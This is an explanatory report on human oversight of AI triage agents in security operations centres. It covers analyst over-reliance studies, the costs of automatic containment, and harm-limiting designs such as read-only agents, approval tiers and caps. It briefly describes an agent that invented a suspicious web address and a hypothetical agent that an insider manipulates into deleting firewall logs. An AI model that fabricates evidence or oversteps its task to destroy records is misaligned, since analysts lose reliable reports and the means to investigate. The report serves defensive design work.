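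The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes by reversing some verdicts and attaching explanations the agent had written for similar emails. For example, a malicious message impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a real Microsoft 365 message. Every set of 25 emails included one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. This gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" ones were correct.

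| Agent's verdict | Analysts' mistake | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", wrongly | Missed the threat | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | Called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correctly | Called a harmless email malicious | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", correctly | Missed the threat | 12% | 18% |

A false "not malicious" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the malicious email. About 26 of 56 analysts missed it, compared with 9 of 52 without the false verdict. Each analyst saw only one such email, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The analysts were professionals paid to do a familiar task, and they knew that about one in 20 "not malicious" verdicts was wrong.

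The agent's wrong "malicious" verdicts had no statistically significant effect on analysts' error rate, and Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp them. The trial was too small to be sure of this, since by a rough calculation the true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of 13 percentage points to an increase of 25. The analysts corrected fewer than half of the agent's false alarms. They did no worse than colleagues without the agent mainly because those colleagues were also bad at recognising the same emails as harmless.

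The order of the emails may explain part of the 29-point gap in missed threats. Analysts with the agent reached the mislabelled threat among their last 20 emails, when they may have been tired, while the others could reach it at any point. The third group saw the emails in the same order as the analysts with the agent, but without the verdicts. Its results could have settled this, but Bono leaves them out of the comparison of mistakes.

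### Faster and, on average, more accurate

Bono's main finding is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. Bono calculated both figures by assuming that the agent makes no mistakes and that emails it calls harmless close without review. The first assumption is generous because only 11 of the 93 emails were malicious, and an agent that finds 80% of threats would catch all 11 about one time in 12.

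With the planted errors included, analysts found about five times as many malicious emails per minute, and F1 rose by 48%. The gain falls to about three times if 20% of the emails are malicious instead of 12%, because analysts have fewer harmless ones to skip. Bono attributes about 83% of the productivity gain to skipping harmless emails and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

Precision, the share of emails called malicious that really were, improved most, from 42% for unaided analysts to 88% for analysts with the error-prone agent. Recall fell from 79% to 70%, although the drop was not statistically significant after adjusting for experience.

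Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) also reports large gains. It compared analysts with and without Dropzone AI's investigation product in simulated cases. Those who had it finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate, and their work stayed thorough as they tired. This is some evidence against the fear that AI makes analysts careless, but the study tests one vendor's product and reads in places like an advertisement for it. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of oversight, because a tool that is usually right will raise the average even if analysts accept every mistake it makes. After using the product, 94% of participants had a more positive view of AI in cybersecurity, which could make them less inclined to check its work.

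### Should harmless verdicts close without review?

Microsoft's product already closes the emails that its agent judges harmless. Bono recommends this, arguing that analysts who review such emails mostly agree with the agent anyway, so the review achieves little. The trial's own figures allow a test. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent flags 80 of them and clears the other 20 (the totals are rounded separately):

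| Who reviews what | Caught among the 80 flagged | Caught among the 20 cleared | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts review only flagged emails | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Analysts review everything and see the verdicts | 70 | 11 | 81 |
| Analysts review everything without the agent | 66 | 17 | 82 |

Human review achieves more than Bono suggests. Even analysts who see the misleading verdict catch about 11 of the 20 threats that the agent cleared, while automatic closing catches none. But they also dismiss ten threats that the agent had correctly flagged.

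But those 11 threats take a long time to find. At the trial's rate of malicious email, the agent would clear about 745 emails, including the 20 threats. Analysts with the agent spent about 1.8 minutes on a harmless email and 2.8 on a malicious one. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but nobody could open a folder of screenshots and judge an email in two seconds.) Analysts would therefore need about 22 hours to read everything the agent cleared, or two hours for each extra threat, and they would wrongly flag about 100 harmless emails. Among the emails the agent flagged, they would find a threat about every four minutes.

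Whether two hours is too much depends on what a missed email could do and what else the analysts have to read. A team with a backlog of serious alerts might stop more attacks by working on those. At a company where one stolen password opens the payroll system, two hours is worth spending. Every email in this queue is also there because an employee thought it looked wrong, so closing it automatically overrules that employee's judgment.

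Real mistakes are probably harder to catch than planted ones. The agent had originally classified the planted threats as malicious, so they may have contained fairly clear warning signs. An email that the agent misclassifies on its own may mislead people too, and the agent's explanation would fit it better than an explanation borrowed from another email. Analysts might therefore catch fewer than 11 in 20 real mistakes, which would strengthen the case for saving their time but also mean that human review offers less protection than the trial suggests.

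Microsoft sells the agent, so it has an interest in the answer, and Bono recommends the way the product already worked. Random assignment and planted errors still make this a much better test than most vendors publish. Its data support automatic closing as a way to save time, but also show that it misses about one malicious email in ten that a reviewer would have caught.

### Why practitioners worry about over-reliance

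Thurner and colleagues asked their 25 interviewees to rate five risks of using language models in a SOC. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, above hallucination, where a model invents facts. One security chief said that in a SOC "you don't get a second chance to patch the mistake". The researchers supplied the list of risks, which may have prompted some of the concern, but the ranking makes sense because an invented fact does most of its harm when an analyst believes it.

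The interviewees mostly blamed people and working conditions. They said tired or hurried analysts take the model's answer as a shortcut, juniors trust it more than seniors do, and sharing a decision with a machine makes people feel less responsible for it. A SOC manager described how checking might fade when someone finds that the model works well, skips a review because that is easier, and then skips the next one, until the model is making decisions that nobody agreed to hand over. A few interviewees admitted they did not always verify the output. The true number may be higher, since this is awkward to tell a researcher.

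Most interviewees wanted models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to a person. But the analysts in Microsoft's trial let 54% of the agent's false alarms stand, so reviewers would probably miss many of them. The extra alerts would also add to the fatigue that SOCs bought the models to relieve. Staffing the final check is also a problem, because some interviewees thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others considered the models most helpful to juniors.

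### What analysts at a university kept and changed

In the interviews, people described what they believe they do. Banstola and colleagues watched analysts at work in the university SOC. Two researchers joined the team, worked regular shifts and built their triage agent around how the analysts investigated. The analyst who closes a ticket signs the final report, even if the agent drafted it.

The six analysts who used the agent reused text from its draft in 98 of 108 closing reports (91%), and in 35 of those they kept the text word for word. They accepted its conclusions less often, keeping its verdict in 67% of cases and its recommendation in 69%. Typically, an analyst pasted in nearly the whole draft and deleted the action proposed at the end. The 91% therefore reflects typing saved more than trust in the agent's judgement, so it isn't strong evidence of rubber-stamping.

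Analysts removed recommended actions from 34 tickets and never added one. They accepted all 38 recommendations that came with a benign verdict, and they deleted the agent's expressions of doubt from 26 reports. Many of these decisions were probably right, because the analysts had knowledge of the university that the agent lacked. But the pattern would look much the same if the reviewers were good at correcting an overcautious agent and poor at noticing what it had missed.

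In one case the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst asked where the address had come from and discovered that the agent had made it up. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign of vigilance, which is reasonable for that analyst. But on 91 of the 108 tickets, nobody sent the agent another message after the opening request, so questions like this were unusual.

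The study's conditions also favoured careful checking. Managers gave access only to experienced analysts, partly so that they would notice errors, and those analysts chose to use an experimental tool at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues say that trust may change if a SOC formally adopts such a tool. Habits were already changing during the study. Towards the end, one of the three heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Those three estimated that the agent saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time, although the recorded times clearly support only two of the estimates.

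### Judging before seeing the verdict

One remedy is to hide the agent's verdict until the analyst has recorded their own. This is an example of cognitive forcing, psychologists' term for measures that interrupt automatic agreement. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

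*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often find the most effective of these measures frustrating or cumbersome. An analyst with 50 alerts waiting might enter any answer just to see the verdict. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a milder measure, a ten-second pause before the final decision, used only when a user's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. The pause reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

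A less obvious drawback of judging first is that it makes people resist good advice as well as bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. People who were right kept their judgement 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, but people who were wrong changed their minds only 34% of the time when the AI was right.

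Berger and colleagues therefore propose that the person and the AI judge each case separately, with the person never seeing the AI's verdict. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Across the ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. In the cases where the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate, because people working alone tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

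The method would catch about 91 of the 100 malicious emails in Microsoft's trial, compared with 81 when analysts review everything with the verdicts visible. This estimate assumes that the agent and the two analysts make their mistakes independently, which Berger and colleagues' results suggest is too optimistic. One analyst would also have to read every email, and a second would have to read about a third of them. That would use up the time the agent was supposed to save, so the method suits a few important decisions better than a long queue.

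### Evidence for and against

A tool could also leave out the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed tools that give evidence for and against each possibility and let the user decide. For the Lisbon login, such a tool might list the new country and unfamiliar address on one side and the company laptop and hotel booking on the other.

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tried this on network intrusion alerts in *ContextBuddy*. Thirteen people without SOC experience classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and 24% faster with the assistant. However, the assistant also picked out which information was relevant to each alert, and that may account for the whole gain. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested the idea more directly and found no significant improvement in people's decisions. Participants had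 to ask for the evidence, and many made little use of it. These results give a SOC little reason to expect that listing both sides will make its analysts more careful.

### Sources that are easy to check

Many of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted a model to give its reasons and sources. Reasons can backfire. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI model that was sometimes wrong. This is how often they agreed with its wrong answers:

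| What came with the wrong answer | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% |
| An explanation | 83% |
| Links to sources | 68% |
| Both | 77% |

Links made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, but adding an explanation cancelled most of the benefit. This matters for triage because agents usually explain every verdict. Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves. People then agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanations were consistent.

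The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, participants who opened links were right more often than those who didn't (37% against 24%), though they may already have been more careful. Links can also reassure people who don't open them. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) cites research in which randomly generated citations increased users' trust.

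A source therefore needs to be quick to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. At the university SOC, the agent at first reported search results as text, and analysts used it for only three tickets in the first four weeks. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. The model could write only text, so it could not have faked the screenshots. Use rose sharply, and analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the next 105 tickets.

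The screenshots made analysts more willing to use the agent, but the study did not measure whether they caught more of its errors. A screenshot shows what a search returned, including empty results, which often misled the agents in ALERT-BENCH. But an empty result looks the same whether there was nothing to find or the agent searched in the wrong place. To tell the difference, an analyst would have to check the search itself, and a fixed list of steps could require that check. Ndichu and colleagues report that an explicit structure for investigations has made analysts measurably more consistent.

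## When does waiting for a person cost more than acting wrongly?

An alert can wait for hours before an analyst opens it, and checking the evidence behind it may take several more minutes. This delay usually does little harm when the alert is false, but a real intruder keeps working until somebody responds.

### How fast intruders move

After breaking into one computer, an intruder usually tries to reach others on the same network, and the time this takes is called breakout time. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals' breakout time averaged 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. ReliaQuest, which handles security for other companies, found an average of 34 minutes among its customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026). KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident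 Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 incidents and gives the time until intruders stole data.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average breakout time | About 48 minutes | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Average breakout time | 48 minutes | 34 minutes | Infosecurity Magazine, ReliaQuest |
| Time to data theft, fastest quarter of intrusions | 285 minutes | 72 minutes | KBI.Media |
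| Containment by hand, average | 6.3 hours | 16 hours | ReliaQuest |
| Containment with automation | 3 minutes at best | 4 minutes on average | ReliaQuest |

All these figures come from companies that sell fast response. The 16-hour figure is the least convincing, because analysts are unlikely to have become two and a half times slower in a year. Perhaps the customers who still respond by hand are now the least equipped, or automation handles the easy cases. But even a tenth of 16 hours is 96 minutes, about three times the average breakout time.

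Criminals have also removed a delay that used to help defenders. Often one group breaks in and passes the access to another, which then installs ransomware. Kutscher (2026), of Google's incident response business Mandiant, reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second can start whenever it likes, though ransomware doesn't necessarily follow within seconds. Kutscher therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent.

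Many intrusions are much slower. The median dwell time reported by Mandiant, the period an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices, was 14 days in 2025, and 122 days for espionage. Faster containment doesn't shorten this period, because containment starts only after an alert.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attacks involve tools designed for authorised security testing, in which AI agents look for and exploit weaknesses. The NCSC says these tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run.

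The change is recent. Three weeks earlier, officials were warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The tools will probably improve. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute (KBY Technologies, 2026, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*).

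The NCSC also says that the attacks exploit no new kinds of weakness, that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them, and that they are noisy and so easy to detect. Automatic response is safer against noisy attacks because software can recognise them with more confidence. It would be less necessary if organisations followed good practice, but an organisation that has neglected its basic defences for years can't fix them all in half an hour.

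### What automatic containment has achieved

Microsoft describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. Two of Defender's detection engines raised alerts about an employee's computer at 09:23:20. The software decided at 09:25:02 to isolate the computer and finished isolating it at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the alerts. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity.

The 128 seconds don't include anything that happened before detection. According to Microsoft's timeline, the employee opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had up to 53 minutes before detection, although another part of the account lists the first malicious activity at 09:23:20. One case also can't show what the attacker would have done if the computer had stayed connected.

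Microsoft's claims about ransomware have the same problem. Cyber Security News repeats that Microsoft's software stops such attacks in three minutes on average, and that in early 2024 it saved more than 2,000 devices at one multinational from encryption. Nobody independent seems to have measured how much damage automatic containment prevents. Microsoft could estimate this better, because before release it runs new detectors in audit mode, which records detections without acting on them. Comparing attacks from that period with similar ones after release would show how much damage containment prevented.

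Automation isn't always fast, either. Security Point Break (2026) reports Microsoft's figures for an AI agent that investigates incidents and raises new alerts. The agent took a median of 28 minutes per incident, one minute less than the average breakout time that CrowdStrike reports. A company that waited for such an agent before isolating anything would often be too late.

Still, the argument for acting automatically is strong. An intruder can attack at three in the morning, and many organisations never investigate nearly half of their alerts. An analyst can reconnect a laptop that was isolated by mistake, whereas stolen data can't be recalled. Isolation also helps the investigation. In CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), the consultant Robert Enderle points out that an isolated computer keeps its link to security staff and the evidence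 in its memory, which cutting the power would destroy.

The NCSC plans a national defence system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses, because attackers could "move at machine speed", according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. But Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote in September that defenders can't yet rely on AI agents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) explains that an attacker's program can detect whether a break-in worked, but defenders often have no such clear sign of success. Defenders also work on live systems, where a wrong action can cause the outage they wanted to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

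### A rule for acting or waiting

Whether Chismon is right about a particular action depends on three quantities: the probability p that an alert is a real attack, the damage D the attacker does while the alert waits for a person, and the harm H a wrong action does until someone reverses it.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | H |
| Wait for a person | D | 0 |

The zeros leave out costs that arise either way, such as cleaning an infected computer. Acting now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, and waiting has an expected cost of p × D. Acting is cheaper when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

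p > H / (H + D)

Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, while an intruder left on it would do $50,000 of damage before an analyst responded (both amounts are invented). Isolating the laptop without waiting is then worthwhile if the chance that it has an intruder is above 200 / 50,200, or about 0.4%. At those amounts, it would be worth isolating nearly 250 uncompromised laptops to stop one attack.

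Wrongly isolating a server that processes payments might cost $200,000 in lost sales, while an attack might cost $100,000 during the wait for a person. The threshold for isolating the server without waiting is then an attack probability of 200,000 / 300,000, or about 67%. At a 50% chance of attack, isolating the server has an expected cost of $100,000, compared with $50,000 for waiting.

Chismon's conclusion therefore suits the payment server much better than the laptop. The NCSC advises organisations to judge automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, most of which help estimate H. H is high when an action reaches many machines or stops a critical service, and low when the action is easy to reverse.

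Microsoft's automatic isolation fits the rule in one respect, since it keeps H low by covering workstations rather than servers and ending after a limited time. But its 99% precision is far higher than the laptop example requires. A threshold of 99% would minimise expected harm only if a wrong isolation did 99 times as much harm as the attack. Precision is an average, so Microsoft must act on some alerts it is less sure of. Microsoft is probably this cautious because it sets one standard for customers whose potential losses it doesn't know, and because customers blame it more readily for a wrong isolation than for an attack it was unsure about.

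### How much an error in p matters

The rule works only if p is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of alerts with a probability of 70% are real. The gun detector reportedly gave a bag of crisps a 90% probability of being a gun, which was probably far too high.

Even a large error may not matter for the laptop. If the software's estimate is 80% and the true probability is 0.8%, isolating the laptop is still the better choice. The payment server leaves much less room for error. Microsoft's investigating agent had a precision of 80.1% across 1,088 graded alerts, but only 72.9% for alerts about an intruder's first entry. The latter figure has a 95% confidence interval of 64.1% to 80.2%, so it isn't clear whether an average alert of this kind passes the 67% threshold.

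The agent's precision may also differ from one customer to another. If the ratio of real attacks to harmless activity at one company were half that in Microsoft's sample, and the agent's error rates stayed the same, its precision for first-entry alerts would fall from 73% to 57%. Isolating the payment server on such an alert would then cost more on average than waiting.

Requiring two signs of an attack can raise p. *SecODD* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that cuts off a critical server because it mistakes an approved data migration, which renames large numbers of files, for ransomware. *SecODD* recommends requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment. A migration must be unlikely to produce both signs together. Microsoft calls QNET's two detection engines independent, but both reacted within the same second, apparently to the same activity, so one innocent cause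 could perhaps have triggered both.

### What if the reviewer is slow or wrong?

A faster reviewer reduces both D, because the attacker has less time, and H, because the reviewer can reverse a wrong action sooner. If D and H both grew in proportion to the delay, the threshold would be the same whether the reviewer took five minutes or five hours.

In practice, attack damage and outage costs grow unevenly. Attack damage may jump when the intruder reaches a second machine, and an outage can last long after someone reverses the decision, as Railway's did after Google restored its account. If an analyst could check the payment server's alert in five minutes, the attack damage D might fall to $5,000, while the outage cost H fell only to $100,000 because the server takes hours to restart. The threshold for acting automatically would then be 95%. A company with analysts on duty should therefore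 usually let them decide about such a server.

The rule doesn't require reviewers to be right every time. It compares only what happens before the review, so it still holds if the analyst would make the same mistakes whether the software acted first or waited. For example, an analyst who would dismiss a real attack after a delay might also release a computer that the software had correctly isolated.

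But acting first can change what the analyst sees. CSO Online describes a spring 2025 incident in which an employee entered a password on a fraudulent website. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. Analysts did not realise Defender had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the organisation's security leaders. The containment worked, but the alarm it caused should be counted in H.

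Often nobody reviews an alert at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody ever opens the payment server's alert, in which case a real attack costs $2 million. The average cost of waiting rises from $100,000 to $290,000, and the threshold falls from 67% to 41%. Wrongly isolating the server is much less likely to go unnoticed, because customers who can't pay will complain.

### Ten thousand laptops a day

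The rule treats each alert separately, which can produce absurd results. In the earlier example of a company with a million events a day, about 1% of the detector's 10,098 alerts were real, above the laptop threshold of 0.4%. If each alert concerned a different laptop, the company should isolate all of them under the rule. By this calculation, it would lose $2 million a day in wrong isolations and prevent almost $5 million in damage.

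One mistake is to treat H, the cost of wrongly isolating a laptop, as a fixed $200. That figure holds only if someone can release the laptop quickly. At ten minutes each, the help desk would need nearly 1,700 hours of work a day to release the wrongly isolated laptops. A faulty update that makes the same error on every machine at once creates the same backlog, so multiplying H for a single laptop by the number of laptops doesn't give the total cost.

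The other mistake is setting D at $50,000. If every real threat did that much damage, the company would have been losing almost $5 million a day before it automated anything. Most real threats must do far less, and D should be the average damage across all of them. If that average is $5,000, the threshold rises to nearly 4%, and the company should leave these alerts to its analysts or get a better detector.

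### When outsiders bear the cost

H and D should include everyone's losses, but whoever sets the threshold may count only their own. Suppose the payment server belongs to a company that processes card payments for shops. A wrong isolation costs $200,000, of which the company loses $20,000 in fees and the shops lose $180,000 in sales. The company bears all the damage from an attack.

| | Company's own costs | Everyone's costs |
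|---|---|---|
| H | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| D | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Threshold | 17% | 67% |
| Expected cost of acting when p is 30% | $14,000 | $140,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting when p is 30% | $30,000 | $30,000 |

At 30%, the company saves an expected $16,000 by isolating the server, but everyone together loses an expected $110,000. The company has calculated correctly, and a better estimate of p would not change its decision, but a contract that made it compensate the shops for wrongful outages would.

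Something similar probably happens when online services close accounts. Yassmine Boussihmed's dress shop surely lost far more from its Instagram ban than Meta did. A website that blocks an IP address shared by a thousand people may lose a few visitors it was unaware of.

If outsiders bear the damage from attacks instead, the company will require too much certainty before it acts. Suppose it would bear the full cost of an outage but only $20,000 of the $100,000 attack damage, because the rest falls on customers whose card numbers the thieves steal. It would not isolate its server until p reached 91%. If it bore the same share of both costs, the threshold would be right, but the company would still have too little reason to pay for a better detector.

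Pressure within an organisation can distort its security staff's decisions in a similar way. According to Chismon, some directors may see a defensive mistake that stops the company's computers as about as bad as a successful attack, but the defender is the only one they can shout at. A manager who expects more blame for causing an outage than for failing to prevent one has a reason to set the threshold too high.

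### When attackers provoke the response

An attacker who can predict an automatic response can trigger it on purpose, so that the software locks out the organisation's own staff or disconnects its machines.

CSO Online reports that Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, built a test network with 18 user accounts and simulated an attack on it. Microsoft Defender's automatic containment disabled all 18 accounts, including the administrator's, and left the network's central account system inaccessible. The test network was small, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen at a real company. Microsoft declined to comment on Enriquez's paper.

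The rule fails when an attacker provokes the response on purpose, and better detection can't fix this. Acting then has a cost even when the software has correctly detected an attack, because the action is what the attacker wants. Let q be the share of attacks on the payment server that aim only to get it isolated and do no other damage. Even if an attack is certain, isolating the server has an expected cost of q × H, and waiting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × D. Acting has the lower expected cost only if q is below D / (H + D), which is one third for the server. For the laptop the limit is 99.6%, so provocation hardly affects that decision.

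There is little evidence on how large q is. It is probably small in most places, because an intruder who can imitate a serious attack from inside the network could often use that access for something more profitable. The imitation also alerts the defenders. Provocation makes more sense for someone who mainly wants to cause disruption or wants to keep administrators busy during another attack.

Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, thinks automatic containment is most valuable for understaffed teams but says it needs careful tuning. Otherwise, attackers can use it to disable administrators' accounts and delay the response. Microsoft advises customers to keep automatic containment on. Exempting the administrator's account would have prevented the complete lockout in Enriquez's test, but the software would also not disable that account if an attacker were using it.

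## Which designs limit the harm of a wrong decision?

Microsoft Defender disabled 18 accounts in Enriquez's test network. A limit on how many accounts the software could disable might have prevented this, but better detection would not have, because an attack really was under way. Some decisions will be wrong, and designs of this kind limit the damage they cause. Most of these designs come from engineering practice and official advice, and few researchers have measured how much harm they prevent.

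### Approval tiers

An approval tier is a group of actions that need the same level of permission. The most useful properties for sorting them are how easily someone can reverse the action and its reach, meaning how many people or machines it affects. A company might use these tiers:

| Action | Easy to reverse? | Who feels a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a login session | Yes, the user logs in again | One person | Software |
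| Isolate a laptop | Yes, if the help desk is open | One person | Software, with a review within the hour |
| Disable an administrator's account | Yes, unless no other administrator can log in | The IT team | Analyst on duty |
| Isolate the payment server | Slowly | Every customer | Analyst and the manager who runs the service |
| Wipe a computer | No | One person | Analyst and the computer's owner |

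Without tiers, a company tends to require human approval for every action or for none. Tiers delay the most disruptive actions, and the company has to keep the list of what belongs in each tier current, because a laptop, for example, belongs in a different tier once someone starts running payroll on it.

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully automatic, and assigns each task a level based on its complexity and risk. The paper illustrates the scheme in a simulated security operations center, which is weak evidence that it would reduce harm in a real one.

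Official advice also uses tiers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that several AI agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person approve high-stakes actions as well. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, so a second agent's approval is probably worth less than a second person's.

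### Read-only investigation

A read-only agent can search logs and look up addresses but can't change anything. Banstola and colleagues enforced this at the university SOC with software around the model that let the agent call only a fixed set of lookup functions and checked each request before running it. The model could write "disable this account" in its report, but it had no function for disabling accounts.

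Telling a model never to change anything is a much weaker safeguard than removing its permission to make changes, because the model may misunderstand the instruction or an attacker may persuade it to ignore it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs updates and has permission to write almost anywhere. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the evidence. Removing its write access to the logs would prevent this, however the request was worded. The software should also check before every action that the person asking is authorised to request it, since a permission granted at start-up may be out of date an hour later.

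Banstola and colleagues point out that when a read-only agent's run goes wrong, it wastes an investigation but leaves the SOC's systems unchanged. That protection doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so this design needs less testing than most of the others. However, something else has to contain the attack. A simple program that accepts only a few precise requests, such as "isolate laptop 4471 for two hours", could do this. The agent that reads the attacker's text would then have no direct control over the response.

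An agent with read-only access can still reach a wrong verdict. If a SOC lets the agent's "benign" verdict close an alert, the agent is making a consequential change without altering any computer. An agent that can read everything is also an attractive target for data thieves.

### Temporary and partial actions

Before disabling an account, software can end its open sessions, require a new login or block only the riskiest functions, such as payments. A traveller wrongly flagged for logging in from abroad then loses a minute instead of a day. Restrictions can also expire after a set time unless someone renews them.

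These milder actions sometimes fail. A thief who has the password and can trick the user into completing the second login step can log in again, and now knows that someone has noticed. Some services also keep accepting an old session for an hour or so after an administrator ends it.

Still, a partial action can remove most of the reason for a drastic one. Suppose that wrongly disabling an account costs $3,000, and that a thief could do $97,000 of damage with it before an analyst responds (the amounts are invented). By the cost rule, the software should disable the account if the chance that a thief is using it is above 3%. If blocking payments has already reduced the possible damage to $2,000, the threshold rises to 60%.

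### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

In a staged rollout, a vendor sends a new detection to a small share of computers and watches for trouble before sending it to the rest. With automatic rollback, software withdraws the detection and reverses its actions when a warning sign passes a limit, for example when the same file has been quarantined on half the computers.

Trying the detection on a small group of computers for an hour would probably have exposed Defender's mistake about the root certificates, because nearly every Windows computer has them. Rare errors are harder to find. If a detection removes something important on one computer in 1,000, a trial on 100 computers has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. A large vendor can run the trial on 10,000 computers and expect about ten cases, but a single company usually can't. A trial also delays protection for everyone outside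 it, which matters when an attack is spreading quickly.

Rollback has to work on a computer that has lost its connection, and McAfee's correction in 2010 didn't. On Juniper's network routers, an administrator can make a change that reverses itself after ten minutes unless the administrator confirms it, so a change that locks the administrator out doesn't last. Antivirus software could likewise restore a quarantined system file unless someone confirms the quarantine in time. A timer is riskier for isolating a computer, because an intruder could wait for it to run out.

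The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend giving an AI agent more autonomy gradually and taking some back after failures. This can be slow, because an agent that makes no mistakes in 300 reviewed decisions could still have a true error rate as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions without a mistake. The count should restart when the model is replaced, since Tsegai and colleagues found that replacing the model behind AIDA changed its errors considerably.

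### Caps and protected lists

A cap limits how many machines or accounts software can act on before a person must approve more. With a cap of three accounts an hour, 15 of the 18 accounts in Enriquez's attack would have kept working until someone decided what to do.

Caps help against errors that affect many machines at once, and against attackers who provoke a response on purpose. But they do harm in a real outbreak. If ransomware reaches 200 computers in ten minutes, a cap of 20 will stop the automated response before it reaches most of them, and an attacker could use up the cap with decoys. The system should therefore alert someone as soon as it reaches the cap. It also has to keep one central count for all computers. In the Defender incident, each computer deleted only its own two certificates, so a separate limit on each computer would not have stopped it.

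A protected list names components that software may not remove, isolate or disable without approval, however high its confidence score. Obvious entries include Windows' root certificates, svchost.exe and the server that handles everyone's logins. Microsoft advises customers to keep at least two emergency administrator accounts and monitor every use of them.

Attackers will look for anything the software leaves alone, so an exclusion should block the automatic action but not the alert, and it should expire unless someone renews it. Where possible, it should identify a file by its cryptographic fingerprint, because names are easy to imitate, as Dhananjeyan and U found with the Sigma exclusions.

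### What happens when a case reaches a person

A reviewer needs to know the evidence, the proposed action, what that action would disrupt, how to undo it and how long there is to decide. A probability alone is less useful, because a reviewer can take "30% malicious" as a reason to close an alert even when a missed attack would be very damaging.

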